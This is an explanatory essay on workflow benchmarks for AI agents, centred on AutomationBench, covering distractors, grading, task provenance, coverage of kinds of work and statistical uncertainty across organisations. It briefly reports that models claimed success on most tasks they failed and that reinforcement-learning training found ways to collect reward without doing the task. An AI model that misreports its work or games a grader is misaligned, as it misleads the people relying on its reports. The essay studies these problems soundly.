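# Benchmarks built from a few organisations' workflows: limits to generalisation and tuning to distractors

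## What a workflow benchmark measures and how its score can mislead

A workflow benchmark tests whether an AI agent can carry out work procedures in a real or simulated workplace system. The agent might mark a sale as won in a customer database, move a meeting or approve an invoice. It consists of a language model and its harness, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control code that let the model act as well as write. Clifton (2026) explains in *Introducing AutomationBench* that Zapier, whose software connects other companies' web applications, built such a test to choose which models to deploy. Existing benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, but did not show whether a model could finish office work without breaking something along the way.

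Anyone who builds a workflow benchmark needs real procedures to copy, and these are found inside companies, so the benchmark often has a narrow base. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), the paper that describes Zapier's test, reports that earlier tests of agents covered four websites (WebArena), nine apps (AppWorld) and four domains (τ³-bench). Other tests cover more software, such as Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks on 137 sites, but this does not necessarily mean they cover more organisations.

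Scores on these benchmarks can mislead in two ways. The work in the benchmark may be unlike work elsewhere. A system may also have learned what the benchmark's wrong answers look like, and may avoid them without doing the work.

### The parts of the test

AutomationBench has five parts that most tests of this kind share. The instruction is a short request in ordinary language, such as a colleague might send. The agent cannot ask questions after receiving it. The simulated systems imitate workplace software, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and are full of fictional data. The agent operates them through an API (application programming interface, the set of commands one program uses to operate another). It has two tools. One searches the API descriptions by keyword and returns the five closest matches, and the other sends a command. The agent has to work out which commands exist as part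 of the task.

Policy documents, which may be spreadsheets or emails, contain the organisation's rules, and a rule may require something other than what looks sensible. Distractors are plausible but wrong or irrelevant records, tools, documents or answer options, such as an out-of-date exchange rate or a customer with nearly the right name.

The last component is the grader, a program that inspects the systems once the agent has stopped and compares them with a list of checks. The agent's own account of what it did does not affect the score, which is sensible because Shepard and Salimans found that Opus reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. They also give no partial credit because, they argue, businesses do not want partly finished workflows.

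### Two clashing meetings

In one published task, a Zoom meeting and a Google Calendar event overlap at 2:00 PM on February 20, 2026. The agent must look up the company's meeting priority policy in a spreadsheet, decide which meeting takes priority, and put the tag "[RESCHEDULED]" in front of the other meeting's title. It must then post a note in the Slack channel #ops-updates with both meetings' ID numbers, stating which one took priority and which one moved.

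A careful agent lists the Zoom meetings and finds "Q1 Product Review – External" at 14:00, with two registrants from outside the company. It then finds an "Executive Strategy Session" in the calendar at the same time, with the chief technology officer among the attendees. The policy ranks meetings with a top executive first, then those with the word PRIORITY in the description, then those with external attendees, then all others. The strategy session falls in the first category and the product review in the third, so the product review has to move.

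Around these facts Shepard and Salimans placed a good deal that could lead the agent astray:

| What the agent comes across | Why it might mislead | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom meeting "Product Review – Internal" | Similar name, and PRIORITY in its agenda | It starts at 10:00 |
| Zoom meeting "Partner Onboarding – PRIORITY" | PRIORITY in its title, and external partners | It starts at 15:00 |
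| Zoom meeting "[RESCHEDULED] Q4 Pipeline Review" | It starts at 14:00 | It already has the tag |
| Calendar event "APAC Sales Sync" | Its description mentions 2:00 PM Pacific time | It starts at 19:00 UTC |
| Email from an outside partner | The partner calls the product review critical and wants the strategy session moved | Only internal leadership may amend the rules |
| Slack channel #general | A natural place for an announcement | The note belongs in #ops-updates alone |

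*AutomationBench* has eleven checks for this task. Five require that, at the end, the product review has its tag, the strategy session keeps its title, and the Slack note contains the strategy session's name, the Zoom ID and the calendar ID. The other six require that the agent has not tagged the strategy session, altered any of the four decoy meetings, or posted in #general.

Seven of those eleven checks pass before the agent does anything, so an idle agent would earn 64% with partial credit and zero under the strict rule. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), an account by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis of its own run of the benchmark, calls checks of this sort guardrails and the things an agent must bring about objectives. In the firm's later results, on its *AutomationBench-AA* page, the small model Gemma 3 27B breaks no guardrails, presumably because it does so little.

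The grader looks for exact strings in the Slack note, but none of its checks covers which meeting the note names as the winner. An agent could tag the right meeting, name the wrong one to the operations team, and still pass, at least in the published version of the task, which Shepard and Salimans simplified for illustration.

### Where the tasks came from

To find workflows that are difficult to set up, Shepard and Salimans started with those that customers had sent along with negative feedback on Zapier's Agents service. They kept only the structure of each workflow, with no confidential data. They clustered the workflows, matched them to six business domains (sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and HR), and gave the patterns to language models as inspiration. Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 all helped generate the tasks, over many passes. The tasks draw on 47 simulated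 apps and about 500 API endpoints, the addresses to which a program sends commands.

Clifton says that Zapier chose the six domains from the most common uses across the 3.7 million companies on its platform. The patterns in the benchmark come from users at those companies who were unhappy enough with one agent product to send feedback, so 3.7 million is not the sample size. Using this feedback is a sensible way to find difficult tasks but a poor way to find typical ones.

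When a task was too easy for models, Shepard and Salimans made it more difficult, which the paper calls hardening. They added irrelevant data, put key facts where only a tool call would reveal them, gave wrong entries names close to the right ones, and wrote strict policies with overriding priorities. They found these techniques by experimenting with what is difficult for current models. Hardening can make a task impossible, so they also wrote a hint sheet for each task, with the endpoints to call and clues about the values to send, but not the values themselves. Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the benchmark itself, but with the hints, even small models such as Haiku scored around 80 to 100%. Haiku also scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks without the noise.

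The gap between those figures indicates that, at least for a small model, AutomationBench mostly measures finding the right place to look and ignoring distractors. What any score means therefore depends largely on how the builders produced those distractors.

Six hundred of the finished tasks are public, 100 for each domain. Official scores come from a private set, which Artificial Analysis puts at 657 tasks. Shepard and Salimans started the private set from a distribution similar to the public one, then applied extra hardening techniques so that a model could not do well by mastering a few known difficulties. They expected people to practise on the public tasks, which is easy to arrange. The benchmark runs on software from Prime Intellect, which says its project with Zapier turned evaluations into environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Shepard and Salimans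 ran such training themselves, found several ways for a model to collect the reward without doing the task, and strengthened the grader against them.

### What the scores have been

When AutomationBench was published in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of its tasks, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6% and GPT 5.4 at 7.6%. The highest overall score that Zapier listed in late November was 56.3%. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* in early December 2026, the best result in each domain ranged from 43% in HR, by GPT-6.2 Astra, to 68% in marketing and in operations, by Gemini 4 Neon. Models have plainly become far better at this test in under eight months, but the rise from 10% to 56% may not be a like-for-like measurement, because the leaderboard is now at version 1.0.6 and Shepard and Salimans had planned to keep fixing bugs.

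A model's score depends on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis runs the same private tasks as Zapier but scores the share of objectives a model completes without breaking guardrails, so a model can get credit for unfinished tasks. Gemini 4 Neon had reached 79.3% under this rule by late November, while the best score under Zapier's strict rule was 56.3%. The first score might be useful to a company that will check the agent's work and complete what is missing, but a company that will leave the agent unattended should look at the second.

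The tools a model is given also affect its score. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8% when Shepard and Salimans replaced the raw APIs with Zapier's ready-made actions, and to 14.3% when they offered only the actions each task required. A score therefore depends on the harness, the grading rule and the benchmark version as well as the model.

Models with similar scores can also have different abilities. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 0.3 percentage points apart in April, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Both models solved only 17% of the tasks that at least one of them solved. Some of this difference must be luck, since each score came from a single run and a model that scores near 10% may well pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. But if some of the difference is real, the second-placed model could be better for a company whose work resembles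 one part of the benchmark.

The type of work that agents find hardest also varies between results. In July, Artificial Analysis found finance the hardest domain. Across the models it tested, agents completed about a third of finance objectives, compared with roughly 60% in support and operations. By December, the best strict score was 65% in finance and 46% in support. The two comparisons use different rules and different models, so any claim that "finance is hard for AI" should be treated with caution.

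### From a score to a workplace

Suppose a finance manager reads that a model passes 65% of finance tasks. To predict how it will handle her own office's invoices, she has to generalise twice, first from the tasks in the benchmark to the rest of the work at the organisations that supplied them, and then from those organisations to hers.

In measurement theory, construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for organisations, tasks and conditions outside the test. The inference from tasks to the work behind them needs some of both, because the tasks must require the same skill as the work and cover enough of it. The inference to another organisation depends mainly on external validity, since even a faultless test of how one company approves invoices may be a poor guide to a company with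 different rules and messier records.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) treats construct validity as a kind of external validity, which concerns how well an experimental setting relates to the claim that researchers make from it. Keeping the two apart is more useful because they need different repairs. For example, adding tasks from fifty more organisations will not fix a test that rewards the wrong skill.

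Researchers had come to treat ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, as measures of general ability in vision and language respectively. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can measure general ability, and that the tasks in these benchmarks seem to have been put together from whatever the builders had to hand. They view tightly scoped benchmarks more favourably, such as those in speech recognition or machine translation, where one can ask whether the test reflects the practical job.

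By that standard, a workflow benchmark has a sound basis, because updating the correct record is a practical job and the grader can check whether it happened. Its score becomes misleading when it is used to support claims about work the tasks don't cover. Zapier's leaderboard carries the question "Can AI models do real work?", but its scores are evidence only about the sort of work that Zapier's customers struggled to automate.

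### Learning the distractors

Tuning means changing a system in response to benchmark results, through its training, its harness or its developers' choices. A developer who reads failed runs and adds a line to the prompt about stale spreadsheet rows has tuned the system without retraining the model.

People often discuss the risk as contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may have memorised individual tasks. It might answer that the product review is the meeting to move without using the policy. A private test set protects against this as long as it stays private, because its tasks cannot enter the training data.

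Tuning to distractors is a different problem, and a private set may not catch it. A system tuned this way has learned a distractor pattern, which is a regularity in how a benchmark makes or places its distractors that lets the system recognise them without doing the task. This can happen even if the system has never seen a test task or an answer. If the builders made the public and private distractors by the same method, the pattern holds in both sets and raises both scores.

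Some of these lessons are useful elsewhere. Checking the date before trusting an exchange rate is good practice in any office. Ignoring meetings marked PRIORITY would have helped in the Zoom task, where both meetings with that mark were decoys, but it would cause serious problems in most companies.

An agent that always trusts the newest information would pass one of AutomationBench's example tasks and fail another. In a sales task on Zapier's leaderboard page, the agent finds two exchange rates and two entries for a customer's tier, and the newer one is correct in both cases. In a task about a fire drill, the two newest emails from the facilities team are wrong, one because it is a draft and the other because it has been superseded, so the agent must use an earlier message. A few examples cannot establish what holds across more than 1,200 tasks, but this variety is encouraging.

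### An invented invoice benchmark

A hypothetical benchmark without that variety tests invoice approval at four organisations, with 100 tasks from each. In every task, the agent receives an invoice, must pick the right supplier record from five, and must approve the invoice against it. The benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can compare the tax number, address and bank account on the invoice with those in the records, and consult the organisation's payment policy when something does not match.

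The builder of this imaginary test made each task's four decoys by copying the right record and changing a detail in each copy, such as a digit of the bank account number. The software stamped each copy with its creation date, so the decoys are newer than the right record in all 400 tasks, at all four organisations.

An agent that picks one of the five records at random will pass about 20% of the tasks, while one that always picks the oldest will pass 100% without opening the invoice. The second agent hasn't seen leaked answers or memorised any tasks. If the builder had held out 25 tasks from each organisation, it would pass those too.

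A fifth organisation, also invented, then buys the agent. When a supplier there changes banks, the clerks create a new record and keep the old one. The newest record is the right one, but the agent, despite its perfect score, approves payments to closed accounts. Better decoys would have exposed this agent before anyone bought it, but all 400 tasks would still have come from four workplaces, none of which kept its records the way the fifth does.

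## Checking which work a benchmark covers

None of the 400 tasks in the hypothetical invoice benchmark involved a supplier that had changed banks. The builder could have found this gap before release by taking an inventory, which involves writing down the work the score is meant to cover, recording where each workflow came from, sorting the tasks into kinds of work, comparing them with the work people do, and listing what is missing.

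### Stating the population

The population is the complete set of cases to which someone wants to apply a result. "Finance work" is too vague to define a population, because people will disagree about which tasks belong to it. The builder of the invented benchmark might instead write "supplier invoices that companies with 50 to 500 employees in the European Union processed in 2026, counted by invoice". A reader can then object that all four organisations are in one country, or ask why public bodies are missing. The unit of counting matters too, because counting by money would let a few large and unusual invoices outweigh thousands of routine ones, and the same agent could get quite a different score.

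*BizCompass* (2026), a test of business reasoning, lists 126 occupations as in scope. It collects their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and calculates what share of those tasks its categories match. Readers who disagree with the choice of occupations can redo the calculation with others.

The range of work a benchmark covers often narrows while people are building it. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) set out to cover a wide variety of real work. They multiplied the number of people in each US occupation by its median salary and used the results to identify general managers, nurses, software developers and financial managers, among others. They then dropped nursing and other physical work because their agents act only through a computer, and chose a software company as the setting because several office occupations would fit inside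 it. Each step is reasonable and documented, but a score on the finished benchmark measures performance on work at one software company.

### Where the workflows came from

A provenance list has one row for each workflow, showing which organisation used it, who described it, who turned it into a task, and what they changed.

Four benchmarks illustrate what such a list can reveal. TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 234 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT support, equipment and other internal services. *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) has 1,150 tasks in eight business areas. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks on a desktop computer, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

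| Benchmark | Setting | Who wrote the tasks | What they worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | One imaginary software start-up | The paper's co-authors, among them students, software engineers and project managers | O\*NET task lists, their own experience, and ideas from language models |
| World of Workflows | One ServiceNow developer installation, filled with mock data | Experts, with some help from a language model | Ten rules and ten task templates |
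| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Imitation systems for eight business areas | Contributors recruited through Turing, a data annotation company | Public product documentation and experts' knowledge |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop software and 31 imitation websites | Mostly a small group of in-house annotators | Tutorials, manuals, Reddit discussions and their own work |

None of the four papers describes taking tasks from an identified organisation's records, although TheAgentCompany contains data from real software projects and OSWorld 2.0 adapts real documents. AutomationBench is closer to practice in this respect because it started with workflows that customers had built.

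EnterpriseOps-Gym covers eight business areas: customer service, HR, IT support, email, calendars, workplace chat, file storage and a mix of the other seven. Covering eight areas does not mean that it covers the workflows of eight businesses. Malay and colleagues deliberately avoided relying on any one vendor's data, but their contributors were all between 22 and 37 years old and had degrees in engineering, computer science or a related subject. Experts joined them for areas such as IT support and HR, though people with such similar backgrounds may well share assumptions about how an office runs.

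A benchmark can also cover fewer procedures than its number of tasks suggests. In World of Workflows, only 50 of the 234 tasks require an agent to carry out work from start to finish. The others test whether a model can predict what an action will change, work out which action caused a change, or spot a broken rule. Gupta and colleagues made the 50 by writing five variations of each of ten templates, so for most purposes they cover ten procedures. Each template centres on one of the experts' rules, such as a ban on giving anyone more than three active incidents.

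OSWorld 2.0 shows why a builder should record how many tasks came from each source. Its introduction describes scenarios "surfaced through expert interviews and trained-annotator research", but about 90% of the tasks came from in-house annotators, who learned each field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. XLANG Lab found that interviews with practitioners produced good candidate tasks but were expensive. Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks, partly because respondents found it hard to judge how complex a task should be.

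### What the builders say about their limits

Xu and colleagues say there may be "some disconnect with actual tasks performed in enterprise settings", because people familiar with such workplaces wrote the tasks mostly by introspection. They also warn readers not to conclude from the benchmark alone that a job is at risk of full automation, since it does not cover all the tasks of any occupation. XLANG Lab says that some occupations are underrepresented and that its results by occupation are "diagnostic rather than comprehensive". Malay and colleagues warn that systems trained only to do well on their benchmark "may overfit to specific task patterns or verification criteria". This warning concerns tuning and does not address how well their eight areas represent companies.

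Gupta and colleagues concede that they cover only some of the workflows in one enterprise system, but they expect their insights to carry over to other systems because "the core mechanics of hidden workflows are similar in most settings". A hidden workflow is an automatic process that an agent sets off without seeing it. In their example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, which puts the employee over a three-item limit. One workflow then lowers the employee's security clearance, and a second removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance. The agent receives only messages that its actions succeeded.

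Models would plausibly struggle to account for side effects they can't see, whatever system they work in. With ordinary tool responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 32% of the start-to-finish tasks but only 4% without breaking a rule. When Gupta and colleagues also showed it a log of every change to the database, the figures rose to 58% and 30%. A company with different software can reasonably expect an agent to do better if it can see the side effects of its actions.

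The percentages, however, depend on the ten rules and on how often the workflows collide, and both will differ from company to company. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point when they criticise general-purpose benchmarks, writing that enterprises have "system-specific requirements and unique interactions". Their view on transfer is best treated as a prediction about the type of failure, and a test on a second system could check it.

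### Mapping tasks to kinds of work

Once the builder knows where the tasks came from, the next step is to sort them using a taxonomy that someone else made for another purpose. Builders who invent their own categories tend to choose ones that their benchmark already covers.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, checked which work is covered by 43 agent benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks. They made two taxonomies from O\*NET, which lists 1,016 occupations. The domain taxonomy divides 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, into occupations and then into tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill taxonomy consists of work activities that can occur in any occupation, such as getting information or working with computers, and has 41 of them at its finest level.

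A language model, GPT-5, read each task's instruction alongside the taxonomy and named every category that applied. To save money, Wang and colleagues did not map all the tasks in the largest benchmarks. They drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added little, which left 10,288 tasks in all. They then calculated

coverage = (distinct categories that at least one task matches) ÷ (all categories in the taxonomy)

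The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the model's labels. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, and agreement was 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. In an appendix, three annotators reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark, and the model matched their judgment 92% and 93% of the time. In both accounts, roughly one label in ten is open to dispute. That error rate could not create a large imbalance between job families, but it could easily change whether a family with only one or two tasks counts as covered.

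Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy. Wang and colleagues define coverage by complete paths through a taxonomy, from the broadest category to the finest. However, these figures look like counts at a single level, because 56.5% is 13 of the 23 job families and 85.4% is 35 of the 41 activities. Counting the 5,806 computer-based tasks at the bottom of the domain taxonomy would probably have given a much lower figure for that taxonomy.

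A coverage figure also doesn't show how many tasks fall in each category. Most of the benchmarking effort goes into computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management has only 1.4% of the mapped examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%, though Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering work, and 70% of legal work is digital. Skills are covered unevenly too, with many examples of getting information and working with computers and few of dealing with other people. Benchmark builders should therefore publish the share of tasks in each category as well as the coverage figure.

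*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) maps 452 public benchmarks to the same list of 41 activities and finds that they cover only 24. The other 17 are physical and managerial. It includes ten times as many benchmarks as Wang and colleagues but covers eleven fewer activities. Some of the difference may come from the choice of benchmarks, since Wang and colleagues deliberately added two that involve physical work. But the mapping must also be rather loose, because the 21 benchmarks it lists under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

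### What a ticked category leaves untested

A benchmark counts as covering a job family if it has even one task in that family. Wang and colleagues' sample includes only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, but these cover five of the 23 families. CRMArena, which tests customer management on Salesforce, covers seven. TheAgentCompany also covers seven, although its builders designed it to include many kinds of office work. The number of families covered would therefore be a poor basis for choosing between CRMArena and TheAgentCompany.

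Dividing an occupation into work activities helps show how much of it a benchmark covers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports how many of each occupation's relevant work activities its tasks involve. The tasks involve 2 of 10 activities for economists, where the score is 0.88, and 1 of 10 for purchasing coordinators, where the score is 0.83. Without these counts, a reader might conclude from the score that AI can do most of an economist's job, even though the test leaves out eight of the ten activities.

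Even the finest category in O\*NET does not record how a particular company does the work. In one EnterpriseOps-Gym task, an agent must attach a help article to a customer's case. Under the company's policy, an article from an automated search gets the label "suggested", one that proved useful after the case was resolved gets "resolution", and any other article gets "applied". An agent chose "resolution" for an article it had found by searching, and failed. Another company might use these labels differently or not at all, but a taxonomy of occupations would put both companies' work in the same category.

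This matters for workflow benchmarks because the rules are a large part of what they test. A builder can add a second layer to the map to record how organisations differ. For invoices, this might include who may approve a payment, what happens when an amount does not match, and whether clerks edit an old supplier record or create a new one. No official list covers these differences for every kind of work, so the builder will have to ask people who do the job at several organisations.

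### Comparing with the population and naming the gaps

With the tasks sorted, the builder can compare their shares with those in the population. The figures might come from accounting records at a range of companies or, for broader claims, from national employment statistics. Suppose that the invented benchmark and the real invoices compare as follows, and that an agent has the pass rates in the last column:

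| Kind of invoice | Share of benchmark tasks | Share of real invoices | Agent's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank unchanged, with a purchase order | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Supplier's bank unchanged, no purchase order | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Supplier has changed banks | 0% | 10% | Unknown |

The agent's score on the benchmark is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If the builder weights the pass rates by each row's share of real invoices, the first two rows contribute 0.5 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 65 percentage points. The third row could add from 0 to 10 points, depending on how the agent handles suppliers that have changed banks. The agent would therefore pass between 65% and 75% of real invoices, provided the tasks in each row are typical of their kind.

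Weighting can correct for a category that has too few tasks, although the result will be unreliable if there are only a handful. It can't correct for a category with no tasks, so the builder should name any empty category next to the score. "No tasks involve a supplier that has changed banks" is far more useful to a buyer than "our tasks may not represent all organisations", because the buyer can check whether it applies to them. Weighting also doesn't add any organisations to the original four.

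### Why the gaps fall where they do

The work a benchmark leaves out is rarely a random sample of all work, because its builders choose workflows for reasons that also affect how well agents do on them.

Benchmark builders most often choose tasks because a program can grade the result. Malay and colleagues required every task to have a single correct final state. XLANG Lab tightened the instructions or removed the task when it could not pin down the range of valid answers. Xu and colleagues say that automatic grading made their tasks simpler, and that they left out creative work such as thinking up new products. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern of coverage across all 43 benchmarks to "methodological convenience", since builders favour work that is easy to specify and verify. This may be why the benchmarks include so little management work, much of which has no agreed right answer.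 Agents probably do worse on such work, because training also relies heavily on results that a program can check. Leaving it out is therefore likely to make agents look more capable than they are.

Builders also need workflows that somebody is willing to share. XLANG Lab observes that "production-grade workflows are rarely shared publicly", because they can involve sensitive data, in-house tools or conventions particular to a field. Public material tends to consist of introductory tutorials and isolated problems, and most of OSWorld 2.0's annotators learned from material of this kind. Language models also learn from public material. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was one reason the agents they tested did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, where the data usually stays inside companies. A benchmark made from public procedures may therefore favour the kinds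 of work that models' training data covers best.

The third reason, which lowers scores, is that some builders remove tasks that models find easy or make them harder. Malay and colleagues ran draft tasks on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, partly to find mistakes in the tasks, and discarded the trivial ones. Shepard and Salimans made AutomationBench's tasks harder when models found them easy. Suppose the invented builder drafts 100 tasks, an agent passes 70, and the builder discards 50 of those 70 as too easy. The agent now passes 20 of the remaining 50, so its score drops from 70% to 40% although neither the agent nor the work has changed.

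Selecting for difficulty is sensible for comparing strong models, because tasks that every model passes do not separate them. But it can also distort the ranking, since the models used to filter the tasks may score worse than equally good models that were not used. The score also no longer estimates how often an agent would succeed in an ordinary week. There is no reason to expect this effect to cancel out the other two, so the builder should report how many drafts were discarded and why. Keeping a random sample of all the drafts, including easy ones, would allow a direct comparison with the selected tasks.

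### When a narrow benchmark is enough

It would be unfair to mark a benchmark down for narrow coverage if its builders never claimed to cover the economy. A bank that wants to automate ten of its own processes has no use for tasks from hospitals, so its benchmark may reasonably cover only one job family out of 23. This fits Raji and colleagues' preference for tightly scoped tests.

In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, a study from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026) compared how well their own specialised system and two general coding agents, Roo and Cline, turn diagrams of business processes into working agents. They built the ten test workflows themselves, each with between 9 and 52 nodes, and used only processes in which the inputs determine the correct path, which let them test every possible path. They acknowledge that building their own workflows may have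 introduced bias, and they offer the results as evidence about structured processes of this type "rather than as a claim of universal representativeness".

That fairly states what ten such workflows can support, but it is difficult to keep to. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that the general agents' inconsistent code limits their "suitability for industrial settings". Many industrial processes involve ambiguous requests and human judgment, which Borman and colleagues deliberately left out. Someone who reads only the abstract will come away with the broader claim.

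A narrow claim also needs a population and a comparison, though both are smaller. If the four organisations in the invented example had commissioned the benchmark to choose an agent for their own use, the fifth organisation's habits would be irrelevant. The four would still have to compare the 400 tasks with their own invoices, because their suppliers also change banks.

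## Calculating how uncertain a score is for a new organisation

Even a benchmark with good coverage gives only an estimate of how an agent would do at other organisations. Suppose the builder of the invented invoice benchmark has fixed the decoys so that an agent can no longer pass by choosing the oldest record. A new agent passes 62 of the 100 tasks from the first organisation, 48 from the second, 71 from the third and 39 from the fourth, for an average score of 55%.

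The usual way to calculate a margin of error for a pass rate is to treat each task as an independent draw from a large pool. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 400), or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here it runs from 50% to 60%, and none of the four organisations' own scores falls inside it.

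### Why 400 tasks are not 400 observations

The formula assumes that task results are independent of one another. Tasks from the same organisation break this assumption because they share a payment policy, suppliers and a way of keeping records. An agent that misreads the fourth organisation's policy may fail dozens of tasks for that one reason.

Between-organisation variance measures how much the agent's true pass rate differs from one organisation to the next. The four scores have a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so their variance (the standard deviation squared) is 203. About 23 of this comes from chance, because each organisation's pass rate is estimated from only 100 tasks. The remaining 180 is the estimated between-organisation variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 13.4 points.

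The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of variation in task results that is due to differences between organisations. Passes and failures within an organisation have a variance of about 2,346 on the same scale, so ρ is 180 ÷ (180 + 2,346), or about 0.07. That looks negligible, but its effect grows with m, the number of tasks from each organisation:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With 100 tasks from each organisation, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.071, or about 8. Dividing 400 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of just under 50. This is the number of independent tasks that would estimate the average equally well.

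*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had a loss of this size. It gave 120 prompts to four models five times each, which produced 2,400 responses. The intraclass correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

Nobody can calculate ρ for organisations from a benchmark that covers only one company, such as TheAgentCompany, but other kinds of grouping give some idea of its size. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and found that the median share of variation between projects was 0.034 across 129 systems. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a test of agents that configure computer networks, the broadest task category accounted for between 1.5% and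 7.7% of the variation in scores. The invented 0.07 is towards the high end of these figures, though software projects and task categories are only rough stand-ins for organisations. Even 0.034 would give a design effect of 4.4 with 100 tasks from each organisation.

The interval from 50% to 60% is still about right for the narrower question of how the agent would do on new tasks from the same four organisations. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). A workflow benchmark also needs a level for performance across similar organisations, which are a different population from similar questions.

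### An interval for organisations in general

To estimate the agent's average across organisations like these, the builder can treat the four scores as the sample. The standard error is 14.3 ÷ √4, or 7.1 points. Four values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier should come from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of organisations), which makes it 3.18 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from about 32% to 78%, more than four times as wide as before.

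*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the best-known treatment of this problem for language models. Miller treats a test's questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population, and recommends clustered standard errors when the questions come in related groups. The calculation adds up how much each pair of results in the same group varies together around the average. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

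Miller's formula works well with hundreds of groups but not with four. It gives an interval from 43% to 67% for the invoice scores with the usual multiplier of 1.96, about half as wide as the one from the t distribution. The formula underestimates the variance when there are few groups, and the multiplier doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum for such methods.

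In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known true pass rates and found that ordinary and clustered intervals both missed the true rate too often. Only a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible pass rates and updates it using the grouped results, had the right error rate at every sample size they tried. This method had an advantage because the simulated data followed the model it assumes, but it generally did no worse than the usual intervals when the researchers changed the assumptions about pass rates.

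Qiu used real results from GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates, and variants of one template are so alike that ρ was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which software such as *evalci* (2026) offers, raised this to 85%. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects, intervals made by resampling whole projects contained the pool's score only 53% of the time.

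### Predicting one new organisation

The finance manager considering buying the agent has one office, so the average across organisations is of limited use to her. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, show why with two collections of medical studies. One contains eight trials that agree closely, and the other contains 80 invented studies that disagree widely. Both give the same average effect with the same margin of error, but a doctor could rely on the average in her own clinic only in the first case.

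Higgins and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, which gives a range for the next study rather than for the average. The calculation combines the uncertainty in the average with the variation around it. For the agent's score on 100 tasks at a fifth organisation, it is

55 ± 3.18 × 14.3 × √(1 + ¼)

which runs from about 4% to 106%, or in practice to the ceiling of 100%.

The exact limits are not very reliable, because the calculation assumes a bell-shaped curve, and an upper limit above 100% shows that this curve fits pass rates poorly. Repeating the calculation on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures, keeps the limits between 0% and 100% and gives a range of about 13% to 91%. Higgins and colleagues' formula predicts the true pass rate instead of a score on 100 tasks, but it makes a larger allowance for small samples, using two degrees of freedom for four organisations.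 Its range covers the entire scale from 0% to 100%. With any of the three ranges, the manager still knows little about how the agent would do in her office.

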